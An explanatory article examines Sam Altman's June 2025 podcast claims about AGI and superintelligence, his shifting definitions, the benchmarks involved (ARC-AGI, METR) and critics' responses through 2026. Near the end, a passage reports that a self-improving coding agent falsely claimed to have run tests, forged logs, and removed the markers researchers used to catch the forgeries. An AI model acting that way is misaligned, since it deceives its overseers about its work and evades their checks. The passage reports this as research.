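# Sam Altman on the first OpenAI Podcast (June 2025): his claims about AGI, superintelligence and scientific discovery

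## What Altman said in the June 2025 episode

On 18 June 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released the first episode of its podcast, a 40-minute interview with its chief executive, Sam Altman. Much of the conversation was about ChatGPT as a product and the data centres OpenAI wanted to build. For about three minutes near the start, Altman discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, two ideas that have long shaped how OpenAI describes its purpose. He said AI had already passed the definitions of AGI that many people held a few years before. He also said he would call a system superintelligent if it could discover new science or greatly help people do so.

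Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and has led it since 2019, after some years running the startup investor Y Combinator. His interviewer, Andrew Mayne, is a former OpenAI employee who was there when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. In the podcast's second episode, released on 1 July (OpenAI, 2025), Mayne recalls a meeting about the launch, which staff then thought of as a "low key research preview". OpenAI produces the podcast and advertises it as an account of AI "told by the people closest to the work" (OpenAI, 2025), so hard questioning is unlikely. When Altman made a large claim about AGI, no sceptic was present to ask which definition he meant.

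### The terms he used

AGI has no agreed test. The term usually means AI with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, and The Washington Times (2025) defined it similarly that June, as AI that performs at least as well as humans in all cognitive domains. OpenAI's definition is more demanding. Its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must do most paid work better than people do, and without constant human direction, so a chatbot that passed every university exam could still fail to qualify.

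Altman himself has not kept to one definition of AGI. According to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, he told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". OpenAI had by then drawn up a five-level scale of progress, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, and Altman said that for each level, one could find people who would call it AGI. The next day he wrote in a blog post that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but he did not specify which definition he meant.

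Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *OpenAI Shifts Attention to Superintelligence in 2025* (Jackson, 2025) defines it more loosely as AI with greater-than-human capabilities. In the January blog post, Altman described it as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", a definition that relies on AGI, which is also a vague term.

The last term is "reasoning model". A language model learns to predict what comes next from enormous quantities of text, and an ordinary one starts answering straight away. A reasoning model has had further training that rewards it for getting problems right, so it works through a problem in steps before answering and can go back if it notices a mistake. OpenAI's strongest reasoning model in June 2025 was o3, released two months earlier. The company also had two newer products that did more than chat. Deep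 Research spends several minutes or longer searching the web on a question, then writes a report with citations. Operator uses a web browser for the user, clicking and typing; before its launch, Fortune (2025) predicted that it would be able to write code and book travel. These were the systems OpenAI had when Altman spoke of what "today's systems" could do.

### Three minutes on AGI and superintelligence

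Altman discusses AGI, superintelligence and scientific progress between 4:10 and 7:10, according to the chapter list in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what’s next*. His remarks from that passage are paraphrased here, and the direct quotations further on come from journalists who covered the episode.

Altman began by saying that if someone had asked him or most other people five years earlier to define AGI by the cognitive abilities of software, today's models would be well beyond the definition they gave. He limited the claim to cognitive abilities, which leaves out robots and physical work. He did not say that AGI had arrived, which would be a broader claim. GPT-3 came out in 2020, five years before the episode, and it wrote fluent paragraphs but was unreliable at arithmetic. Altman's claim is partly about o3 and partly about how people in 2020 would have defined AGI, and the second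 part is a guess that no benchmark can settle.

He then predicted that the definition of AGI would keep getting more ambitious, but that more people every year would think AGI had been reached. A more ambitious definition should lead fewer people to think that a given system meets it, so Altman was in effect betting that systems would improve faster than the definition changed. He was also predicting a change in what people say, which could happen for reasons other than capability, such as people growing used to the word.

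The written summaries oversimplify this argument. The fullest, by Tonuno in *Inside OpenAI*, is a machine-generated digest of a blog post about the episode, and it reduces the argument to the point that definitions of AGI keep shifting as AI improves. BriefRead's *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what’s next* calls AGI "a moving target". Someone who read only these summaries would think Altman had just complained that the term was vague, as he had in January. In June he added that the models had overtaken the old definitions and that opinion would follow.

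Altman then said that existing systems already made people more productive and could do economically valuable work. That last phrase echoes the Charter, which sets the much higher standard of outperforming humans at most such work. A listener who knew the Charter might easily think Altman was saying that systems already met that standard, when he had said only that they could do some valuable work.

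Altman then set AGI aside and said a better question was what it would take for him to call something superintelligence. He said a system would qualify, almost by definition, if it could either discover new science autonomously or greatly increase what people using it could discover.

Either condition would be enough to meet Altman's standard. The first, autonomous discovery, means that an AI system reaches a new scientific result without a person steering the work. The second is far easier to meet, since a tool that made scientists several times more productive might qualify without producing any ideas itself, and Altman did not quantify "greatly". Tonuno includes only the first condition, reporting that true superintelligence, in Altman's view, will require abilities like autonomous scientific discovery, which makes his standard sound stricter than it was.

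It is also odd that Altman made scientific discovery the mark of the stage after AGI, because OpenAI had earlier described it as a benefit of AGI itself. Time quotes the company as saying that AGI could help by "aiding in the discovery of new scientific knowledge". A charitable reading is that "AGI" had become a useless word, so Altman picked a milestone that people could check. A less charitable reading is that he needed a new goal once he had said that the old definitions of AGI had been passed.

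Tonuno gives two reasons why Altman was confident that such a thing could come, both drawn from OpenAI's own record. One was the pace of the company's recent advances, especially o3, and the other was Altman's memory of seeing GPT-4, its 2023 model, show signs of reasoning that nobody had specifically built into it. Both are reasons to expect better models, but they are weaker evidence that models will make scientific discoveries, because neither involves a model finding out something that nobody knew.

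### New findings from old data

Later in the interview, Mayne and Altman returned to science and discussed the possibility that AI could make discoveries from data that people have already collected. One of the two examples Tonuno gives is the James Webb Space Telescope, which has sent back far more observations since 2022 than astronomers have had time to study closely. A model could search the archive for patterns that no one had thought to look for.

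The other example is orlistat, which Tonuno presents as an overlooked compound that someone rediscovered. Orlistat has been sold as a weight-loss drug since the late 1990s, so the point was presumably that a known drug can turn out to have a use its makers never tested, and that the clues may already be in published papers. This interpretation relies on a machine's summary of a blog post, which isn't detailed enough to support a more exact one.

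Both examples rest on a reasonable idea about what slows science down. New experiments need telescopes, laboratories and patients, and a language model cannot speed those up very much. Reading existing material needs none of these, and software can do it in bulk. If AI were going to contribute to science early, one might expect it to do so this way. However, a pattern in old data is usually a hypothesis. A suggestion that an old drug treats a new disease still has to go through a trial, which requires laboratories and patients.

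Altman gave no date in the episode for AI discoveries, whether from old data or new experiments, and Tonuno records none. The dates people often attribute to him on this subject come from other statements he made in the same few weeks. On 2 June, at a conference held by the data company Snowflake, he described an agent that could discover new science and, as BigDATAwire (2025) reported, said that handing AI a company's hardest research problems was "not so far away". On 10 June he published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which does name years.

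### The claims, sorted

Altman moved between describing the present, defining words and predicting the future, often within a few sentences, so the three are easy to confuse. His account of superintelligence, for example, defines the term without predicting that such a system will appear. The table separates his main claims and gives any date he attached to each.

| Kind of claim | What Altman said | Date |
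|---|---|---|
| Present | Current models are beyond the definitions of AGI that many people would have given five years earlier | June 2025 |
| Present | Current systems do economically valuable work and raise people's productivity | June 2025 |
| Definition | Superintelligence is AI that discovers new science autonomously, or greatly increases people's ability to discover it | – |
| Forecast | More people each year will think that AGI has arrived, even as definitions grow more ambitious | Every year, no end point |
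| Forecast | AI could draw new findings from existing scientific data | None |
| Forecast | GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, will probably come out | Summer 2025 |
| Forecast | ChatGPT will be drastically different | In five years, so about 2030 |
| Forecast | OpenAI will employ more people in future, not fewer | None |
| Forecast | His children will never be smarter than AI | None |

The table gives no definition of AGI because Altman did not offer his own. He instead described what had happened to other people's definitions.

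MSPoweruser's *Sam Altman Talks GPT-5, AGI, and AI Privacy in OpenAI’s First Podcast* reported that Altman gave no deadline for GPT-5 and would ship it only when it was ready. That is compatible with his remark that it would probably come out in the summer, since he was giving an estimate rather than a deadline. The remark is still the only near-term date in the interview.

### What the press picked up

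Almost none of this made the news. Most of the headlines came from Altman's answer to Mayne's opening question, about how ChatGPT was helping him as a parent. His first child, a son, had been born in February. In *OpenAI CEO says his kids will ‘never be smarter than AI’*, Freedman (2025) reported for Fortune that Altman said he had used ChatGPT "constantly" in the first few weeks. Altman acknowledged that people had long looked after babies without it, but said "I don’t know how I would have done that". By June he was mostly asking it about developmental stages.

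Altman then said, "My kids will never be smarter than AI," which became the episode's most widely repeated line. He did not think this would bother them, and said they would grow up "vastly more capable" than his own generation and very good at using AI. Business Insider reported the remark, and within days Ngo (2025) repeated it in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'* for the Vietnamese outlet VnExpress. Altman had said much the same in January on another podcast, Re:Thinking, where, according to Fortune, he added that "it’s only weird for us in this one transition time".

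Some of the coverage openly mocked Altman. PC Gamer's *OpenAI supremo Sam Altman says he 'doesn't know how' he would have* asked whether he had thought of books, friends or a search engine. Its stronger objection was that people who have AI write everything for them from childhood may become worse at writing, and that it is not obvious why they would be more capable overall. Altman would presumably reply that capability includes what a person can do with the tool, but he did not address this disagreement about what "capable" means. The article also warned that models could degrade as they train on text from earlier chatbots. It noted that some observers thought this was already happening, though the models have continued to improve since.

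Altman said in the interview, "I suspect this is not all going to be good", and predicted that some people would form "very problematic parasocial relationships" with AI, meaning one-sided attachments like those fans have to celebrities. PC Gamer also complained that he showed no sense of the problems, which is a little unfair. TechRadar's *‘My kids will never be smarter than AI’* noted his concern but criticized him for then leaving society to work out the guardrails, which its writer thought was "washing his hands of a problem that OpenAI is creating". The writer was also uneasy about a story Mayne told of a father who, tired of talking about Thomas the Tank Engine, had let his child discuss it with ChatGPT's voice mode instead. Altman replied that kids love voice mode, though OpenAI's guidelines said that ChatGPT was not meant for children under 13.

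Those are fair questions to ask a company that sells the product. Freedman also discussed them, citing Ying Xu, a Harvard education researcher who thinks AI companions can improve children's vocabulary and comprehension but could hold back their language and social development. TechRadar's writer said Altman's thoughts on AGI were always worth attention, but went on to write about his comments on parenting.

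The most quoted sentence of the interview was a forecast about AI, though the reporters who repeated it mostly treated it as a remark about fatherhood. A child born in 2025 will be an adult in the 2040s. If he is never to be smarter than AI, AI must by then at least match an adult in whatever "smarter" covers, and continue to do so. This is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence than the definition Altman offered a few minutes later.

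## Whether the AI of 2025 already counted as AGI

Altman's remark about AGI is a short argument, though he left the last step for listeners to take. In full it goes like this:

1. Around 2020, most people would have defined AGI by what software can do cognitively.
2. The models of 2025 meet that definition.
3. So AGI is here, by the definition most people held in 2020.

The logic is fine, but the qualification in the last line tends to drop off when people repeat it.

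Altman had made this argument before. At a Wall Street Journal conference in October 2023, he said that ten years earlier many people would have called something like GPT-4 an AGI, but now they thought of it as a nice little chatbot. At the Snowflake conference on 2 June 2025, he said that most people would have taken the current ChatGPT for AGI if they had been shown it five years before. GPT-4 is far weaker than o3, so if GPT-4 already met the old definitions of AGI, it was no great achievement for o3 to meet them too.

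At other times Altman spoke as if AGI had not yet arrived. In December 2024 he guessed that it would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* (Heath) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise that AGI could "elevate humanity". A month later, amid rumours of a secret breakthrough, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had told fans to lower their expectations. He wrote on X that OpenAI had not built AGI. These statements are consistent with the podcast if he was using two standards, a low one that the public once held and a higher one of his own.

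### What people meant by AGI in 2020

Altman gave no evidence for his guess about 2020. But some people wrote down definitions of AGI around then, and most were harder to meet than he implied.

OpenAI's own definition of AGI is awkward for Altman, because the Charter requires autonomy and better-than-human performance at most paid work, and o3 had neither. It needed a person to give it a question and then act on the answer. It could help with many jobs, but very few employers could have given it a whole job to do. Altman included himself among those who would have defined AGI by cognitive ability in 2020, which is an easier test, although the Charter was already two years old by then.

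The forecasting site Metaculus opened a question in January 2020 on when the first "weakly general" AI would appear. A single system had to pass a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It also had to score 90% on sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to, do as well as a good student on the maths section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours. These criteria come close to a 2020 definition of AGI based on cognitive abilities. The models of 2025 could easily handle the SAT section and the pronoun test, but nobody had shown one system doing all four tasks.

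Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of OpenAI's claims, published his own list of five tests for AGI in 2022. They included writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description and cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. An AI that passed three of the five by 2029 would persuade him that AGI had arrived.

Most people in 2020, however, had no written definition, and Altman is probably right about them. If they had any test in mind, it was conversation, and machines were very good at that by 2025. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute text chats with a person and a machine at once. The judges picked GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a human character.

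The best defence of Altman's view came from two researchers who didn't work for him, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig. Their *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) argues that the important word is "general". Older AI systems did one thing each, while a language model can attempt nearly any task that can be put into words, including tasks its makers never planned for. The paper compares the models to ENIAC, the computer of 1945, which was feeble but already a general-purpose machine. This is a good argument for applying the term to GPT-4, but it leaves out the idea that made people care about AGI in the first place, that such a system could stand in for a person.

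### How much the models of 2025 could do

The ARC puzzles provide some of the clearest evidence on both sides. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system solves unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored zero. In December 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 75.7%, so anyone who had adopted ARC as a definition of AGI in 2020 would have had to concede that o3 went a long way towards meeting it.

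Chollet and colleagues (2025) then published *ARC-AGI-2*, a harder set of puzzles, each of which at least two people had solved within two attempts. The o3 model scored 3% on this set.

Chollet had already explained why introducing a new test didn't mean changing the standard for AGI. When the first o3 result came out, he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each new test is another attempt to find such tasks, and in 2025 they were still easy to find.

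The models did worse still on autonomy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that o3 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half. The *Remote Labor Index*, released by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video production. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. That figure understates how useful the agents were, because the projects were deliberately varied and some were long, but the agents were still very far from outperforming humans at most paid work.

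Altman seems to have known about these gaps. Notes on Coconote, which appear to come from his TED interview in April 2025, say that current systems lacked continual learning, autonomous improvement and the ability to complete knowledge work from start to finish. Continual learning means getting better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does. Correcting o3, even repeatedly, did not change its underlying abilities.

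### Marketing and the AI effect

Some researchers thought the companies talked about AGI to get attention. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told the news agency AFP in March 2025 that the companies had made big investments and needed them to pay off. OpenAI had that motive, but it also had a reason to choose its words carefully. Declaring AGI would have had legal consequences under its agreement with Microsoft, which the two companies were renegotiating in June. By saying that the models had passed other people's old definitions, Altman could claim some of the credit for AGI without declaring it. It is not known whether he intended this, and a commercial motive would not make his claim false.

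A more substantial objection is that the method itself won't lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a March 2025 report, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They presumably didn't believe that those approaches had already produced it. Marcus has made the same objection for years, arguing that language models learn statistical patterns from their training data and become unreliable when a problem differs enough from that data. O3's score of 3% on ARC-AGI-2 fits that view.

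Andrej Karpathy is harder for Altman to dismiss, since he helped found OpenAI and is enthusiastic about the technology. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He was roughly using OpenAI's original definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person. He said the agents of 2025 couldn't do the work of an employee or an intern because they didn't learn continually and weren't good enough at using a computer. Karpathy and Altman could have agreed on every fact about o3 and still disagreed about AGI, because Altman was using a different definition, which he attributed to the public.

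The natural reply to all these critics is to cite the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling an ability intelligent once machines have it. The usual example is chess, which researchers treated for decades as one of the high points of human thought. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people called it brute calculation. If critics downgrade every ability as soon as a computer acquires it, no system can satisfy them.

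The reply has some merit, but the chess example also shows what is wrong with it. People had expected a machine that played like a grandmaster to be clever in other ways too. Deep Blue could do nothing else, so they learned that chess was a poor test of general intelligence and were right to drop it. Similarly, someone in 2020 who would have accepted exam results as proof of AGI was presumably assuming that a system able to pass the exams could also do the job. By 2025 the models could pass the exams but mostly couldn't do the job, and changing a definition after finding that out is reasonable. Nobody can fairly accuse Marcus or Karpathy of changing theirs anyway, since they were holding the models to standards from 2022 and 2018.

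### GPT-5 and "not a super useful term"

Altman said on the podcast that GPT-5 would probably come out in the summer, and OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. At the launch he compared it to an expert with a PhD, but said it still lacked the ability to keep learning after its release, which he considered important for AGI.

Many critics were disappointed with GPT-5. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Users were angry that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model whose manner they liked, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. The software that chose between GPT-5's fast and slow versions also broke on the first day, which Altman said had made the model seem much dumber than it was.

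Some of the disappointment had little to do with GPT-5's ability. It beat o3 on most benchmarks, but people had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4 and expected a bigger jump. Their reaction is slight evidence against Altman's forecast that more people each year would think AGI had arrived, since many came away from OpenAI's best model yet thinking AGI was further off than they had supposed.

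A few days later, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people at different companies define it differently. Their definitions already differed in June, when the podcast was released.

### From "whooshed by" to "the AGI era"

Altman returned to the term in December 2025, when he suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might have "whooshed by" without changing the world very much so far, leaving a fuzzy period in which some people think it has arrived and others don't. In the same conversation, he said that models still couldn't notice something they were bad at, learn it, and be better at it the next day, which a toddler can do.

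Altman went back and forth over the following months. In a Forbes profile published early in 2026, he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told Forbes that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a short news item, reports this clarification. In New Delhi that February, he said AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. By the summer he thought GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, 龙 reported in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

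Altman gave his firmest date in interviews with TIME for Heath (2026), *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that it would call AGI. He also said that the company's next model, Astra, would be the first to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". Under this forecast, OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had reached AGI, and nobody outside the company might be able to examine the system.

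OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI was using it as one. He was impressed by the progress but thought the announcement undercut it, because people would expect the world to change overnight and it wouldn't.

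Altman's point about the term "AGI" is hard to dispute. OpenAI didn't declare AGI while the Microsoft clause was in force, when doing so would have had contractual consequences. After the clause was gone, OpenAI's president ended a press briefing by welcoming everyone to the AGI era.

Altman was more careful than Brockman that autumn. At a Semafor event in November, an interviewer asked whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own more capable successors. Altman answered that there was no clear line, just as there had been no moment when AGI suddenly existed. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026) described how a viral clip presented this answer as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI and omitted his next point, that its models were "absolutely not" designing their successors without human supervision.

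He was less careful about the singularity, the supposed point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July, as Fortune (2026) reported. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that on another podcast, on 6 December, he said humanity was only "on the eve of the singularity". The two statements are inconsistent, so neither is a reliable guide to exactly how close he thinks the singularity is.

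### What the models of 2026 changed

The case that AGI has arrived is much stronger for the models of late 2026 than it was for o3. o3 had scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, so Altman's critics could no longer rest their case on that test.

Chollet's group, the ARC Prize Foundation, had already launched such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It puts an AI system in an unfamiliar video game on a grid of 64 by 64 squares, without telling it the rules or the goal. The system has a few buttons and must work out what to do across at least six levels of increasing length. At launch, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

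That gap also closed fast, although how far depends on what counts as the system. In August the chipmaker Nvidia announced a score of 100% for an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), explained that the model was unchanged and had scored 30.16% without help. Nvidia had added a memory that persisted when the model ran out of room for text, and a supervisor program that detected when the agent was repeating itself without making progress and prompted it to try another strategy. Chollet replied within hours that 100% on the public demonstration games was not 100% on the benchmark.

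In November ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Giving an agent a memory seems fair, since a person who takes notes isn't cheating. But the more engineers fit the surrounding software to a particular test, the more the score reflects their general intelligence rather than the model's. The standard score is the better guide to how the model would handle a problem nobody had prepared it for, and 70.3% is still remarkable for a test on which models had scored almost nothing in March.

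Inconsistency is now a more telling weakness in AI models than trouble with hard questions. Kelly and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, wrote the 544 questions of *Humanity's First Exam* to be easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Most of the mistakes were in visual perception. By Chollet's rule, AGI hasn't quite arrived, because people can still write questions that are easy for humans but that the best models get wrong. The inconsistency may matter more to an employer than the rule does, since someone who makes elementary mistakes unpredictably needs a colleague to check their work.

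Forecasters given a precise definition were far more cautious than Altman. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This standard is stricter than the Charter's, which requires only most economically valuable work, and one profession that is hard to automate could delay meeting it for years. The respondents also answered before GPT-6 Astra came out, but the gap of more than twenty years between their dates and Altman's is mostly due to the different definitions.

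His forecast about public opinion is harder to check than any of this. Checking it would require a poll that asked similar people the same question each year, and a few prominent converts are a poor substitute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August that AGI had already been achieved for many tasks, as 新智元 reported, but he has a commercial interest because Nvidia sells AI chips. 新智元 also argued that Altman needed to deliver AGI before OpenAI's planned stock-market listing. Better support for his forecast came in February 2026, when Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in Nature that current models already have human-level general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They pointed out that people are considered intelligent without being perfect or expert in everything.

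## Superintelligence defined as the ability to discover new science

In the episode, Altman defined a system as superintelligent if it can discover new science by itself or greatly increase people's ability to discover it. This definition is unusual because it doesn't compare the system with humans, whereas superintelligence is commonly defined as AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field.

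Altman soon gave other definitions. In August 2025 the video journalist Cleo Abram asked him what superintelligence meant and how anyone would know it had arrived. According to The Singju Post's transcript, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), he described a system that did better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and could run OpenAI better than he could. In September, according to Fortune (2025), he told the German newspaper Die Welt that scientific discoveries "humans cannot make on their own" would start to feel like superintelligence. In 2026 OpenAI wrote of AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", as quoted in a news report on europe.pub.

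The August definition is much harder to meet than the one in the June episode. AI research is a science, so a system that outdid OpenAI's researchers would already meet the June definition. To meet the August one, it would also have to manage a company, which it might do very badly. Altman's claim that superintelligence is close is therefore much stronger if he means the August definition.

### AlphaFold, search engines and prime numbers

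AlphaFold is the obvious test case. Google DeepMind built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Determining the shape of a single protein in a laboratory could take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold made biologists better able to make discoveries, so it seems to satisfy the second alternative. But it only predicts molecular structures, and hardly anyone would call it superintelligent.

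AlphaFold fits the first alternative less well, because people chose the problem, designed the system around it and decided what the shapes meant. The definition Altman gave Die Welt is harder to apply. Biologists could have worked out any one of those shapes without AlphaFold, but at their previous pace all 200 million would have taken thousands of years. Whether humans "cannot" do this on their own depends on whether the word covers work that is possible but would take far too long.

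The easiest way to fix the definition is to require a general system, which is probably what Altman meant. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, had sent Abram a question for Altman about when a language model would make a significant discovery. Collison asked Altman to leave aside mathematics and specialised models like AlphaFold, and Altman answered without objecting.

The word "greatly" is still unclear, because Altman didn't give a number for it. A telescope greatly increases what astronomers can discover, but it can be excluded because it isn't AI. A modern search engine is harder to exclude, because it uses AI, works for every science and saves researchers a great deal of time. Ruling it out would require a numerical threshold for how much a system must increase discovery.

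His other statements narrow it down a little. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay he published eight days before the episode, Altman wrote that scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times more productive. He also wrote that superintelligence was close, which implies that it had not yet arrived and that a threefold gain was not enough. When he imagines the future, he tends to talk about doing a decade's research in a year, which is ten times the pace. The essay also mentions a decade's research in a month, or 120 times the pace.

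Ten times would be a sensible threshold, though hard to measure. Scientists' own reports are weak evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

It would also be hard to reach because experiments can limit the pace of research, however intelligent the system is. Suppose experiments take up half the time of a research project and AI cannot speed them up. A system that did all the thinking instantly would then only double the pace. For a tenfold gain, experiments could take up no more than a tenth of the original time. So a system might be far more intelligent than any person and still fail the second alternative because the experiments take too long.

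Altman accepts the general point. Abram asked him when an AI that knew all of physics up to 1899 would come up with general relativity. He replied that for a lot of science it probably won't be enough to think harder about existing data, and that people will need to build new instruments and run new experiments. "The real world is slow and messy," he said. He was more cautious here than in the episode, where he and Mayne discussed how much AI might find in old data. The history of general relativity partly supports both views. One of the main clues was available in 1899, since astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. But the theory's most famous confirmation required expeditions to photograph an eclipse in 1919.

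The first alternative also needs a threshold, because a discovery has to be important or difficult to be evidence of superintelligence. In October 2024 the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer computing project, found a prime number with 41 million digits. The result was new and the software needed no human guidance, but the search was only arithmetic on an enormous scale. Altman told Abram that the definition of "significant" mattered a lot, but he didn't give one.

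A system could easily meet his definition and still fail at ordinary work, because frequent failure is acceptable in discovery but not in most jobs. A model that proposes a hundred hypotheses and gets one right may be very valuable, as long as someone can pick out the right one, but a bookkeeper who was wrong that often would be fired. In August 2025 Altman thought AI was superhuman on one-minute tasks but had a long way to go on tasks that take a thousand hours. Superintelligence as he defined it in June could therefore arrive before AGI as the Charter defines it, even though he presents it as the stage after AGI.

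### Why he chose science

Altman wrote in the essay that "scientific progress is the biggest driver of overall progress." In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), the transcript of a discussion that April, he gave examples of what a decade of progress in a year might bring, including cures for many diseases and new materials for cheap, safe energy. In January 2025 he had described faster discovery as a result of superintelligence, but by June he was defining superintelligence as the ability to discover new science.

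Most economists would agree that new ideas drive growth in the long run, but discoveries help people only when they spread. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease was still killing people in the 1970s. New science can also be harmful. Altman said at the same April event that someone would at some point use a model to develop a pathogen. A system that designed a new pathogen would meet his definition, just as one that cured cancer would.

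A big advantage of scientific discovery as a test is that a model can't have memorised a result that nobody had found, whereas it may pass an exam because similar questions were in its training data.

### "Close to building digital superintelligence"

The essay begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can turn back, and AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the point at which AI starts to improve itself. Altman then wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", but he didn't define superintelligence in the essay.

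Altman gave two main reasons for thinking superintelligence was close. The first was that the hardest scientific insights, those behind GPT-4 and o3, had already happened and would take AI very far. The second was that researchers were using AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The first reason is weaker because, by Altman's own account, current systems could not learn continually, and nobody knew whether fixing that would take another insight of the same kind.

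Marcus responded within hours by posting a picture of Altman's head on a portrait of Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos and went to prison for defrauding its investors. Wilkins reported in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* that Marcus wrote that Altman kept making bigger promises that were harder to keep, and asked whether Holmes had done the same. Altman replied that he couldn't tell if Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest", and pointed to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of happy users. Marcus answered that he would be praising OpenAI if it weren't for the hype, which had "massively overstated" what the technology could do now and in the near future.

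The comparison with Holmes was unfair because she hid that her machines didn't work, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT and see its mistakes. But Altman's reply didn't address the criticism. A product can be enormously popular without its maker being close to superintelligence, and he offered no other evidence that OpenAI was.

Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, was more favourable. He thought recent research suggested that Altman might be right about takeoff, and cited the Darwin Goedel Machine, a coding agent from the Tokyo startup Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune. The agent attempts a set of programming problems, reads the logs of its performance, proposes and makes one change to its code, and tries the problems again. The system archives every working version, even those that score worse than the versions they came from, because a poor version may lead to a good one later.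 After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a common coding test, had risen from 20% to 50%.

This is good evidence that AI can improve AI software, but the agent rewrote the code around a language model and didn't retrain the model itself. Kahn also raised a safety concern, because the agent sometimes claimed to have run tests that it hadn't run, and forged the logs. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect the forgeries.

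Marcus and Kahn were both responding to the essay. Marcus posted a week before the episode, and Kahn wrote the day after its release but based his argument only on the essay. The critics who responded to the episode, at PC Gamer and TechRadar, wrote mainly about children and chatbots and did not discuss Altman's definition of superintelligence.

### "In the singularity"

By April 2026 Altman was saying that superintelligence was "very close now". He compared the mood at OpenAI to early 2020, when he walked around San Francisco in a mask while everyone else carried on as normal. He said "we are now, like, in the singularity" in an interview that the Relentless podcast released on 25 July.

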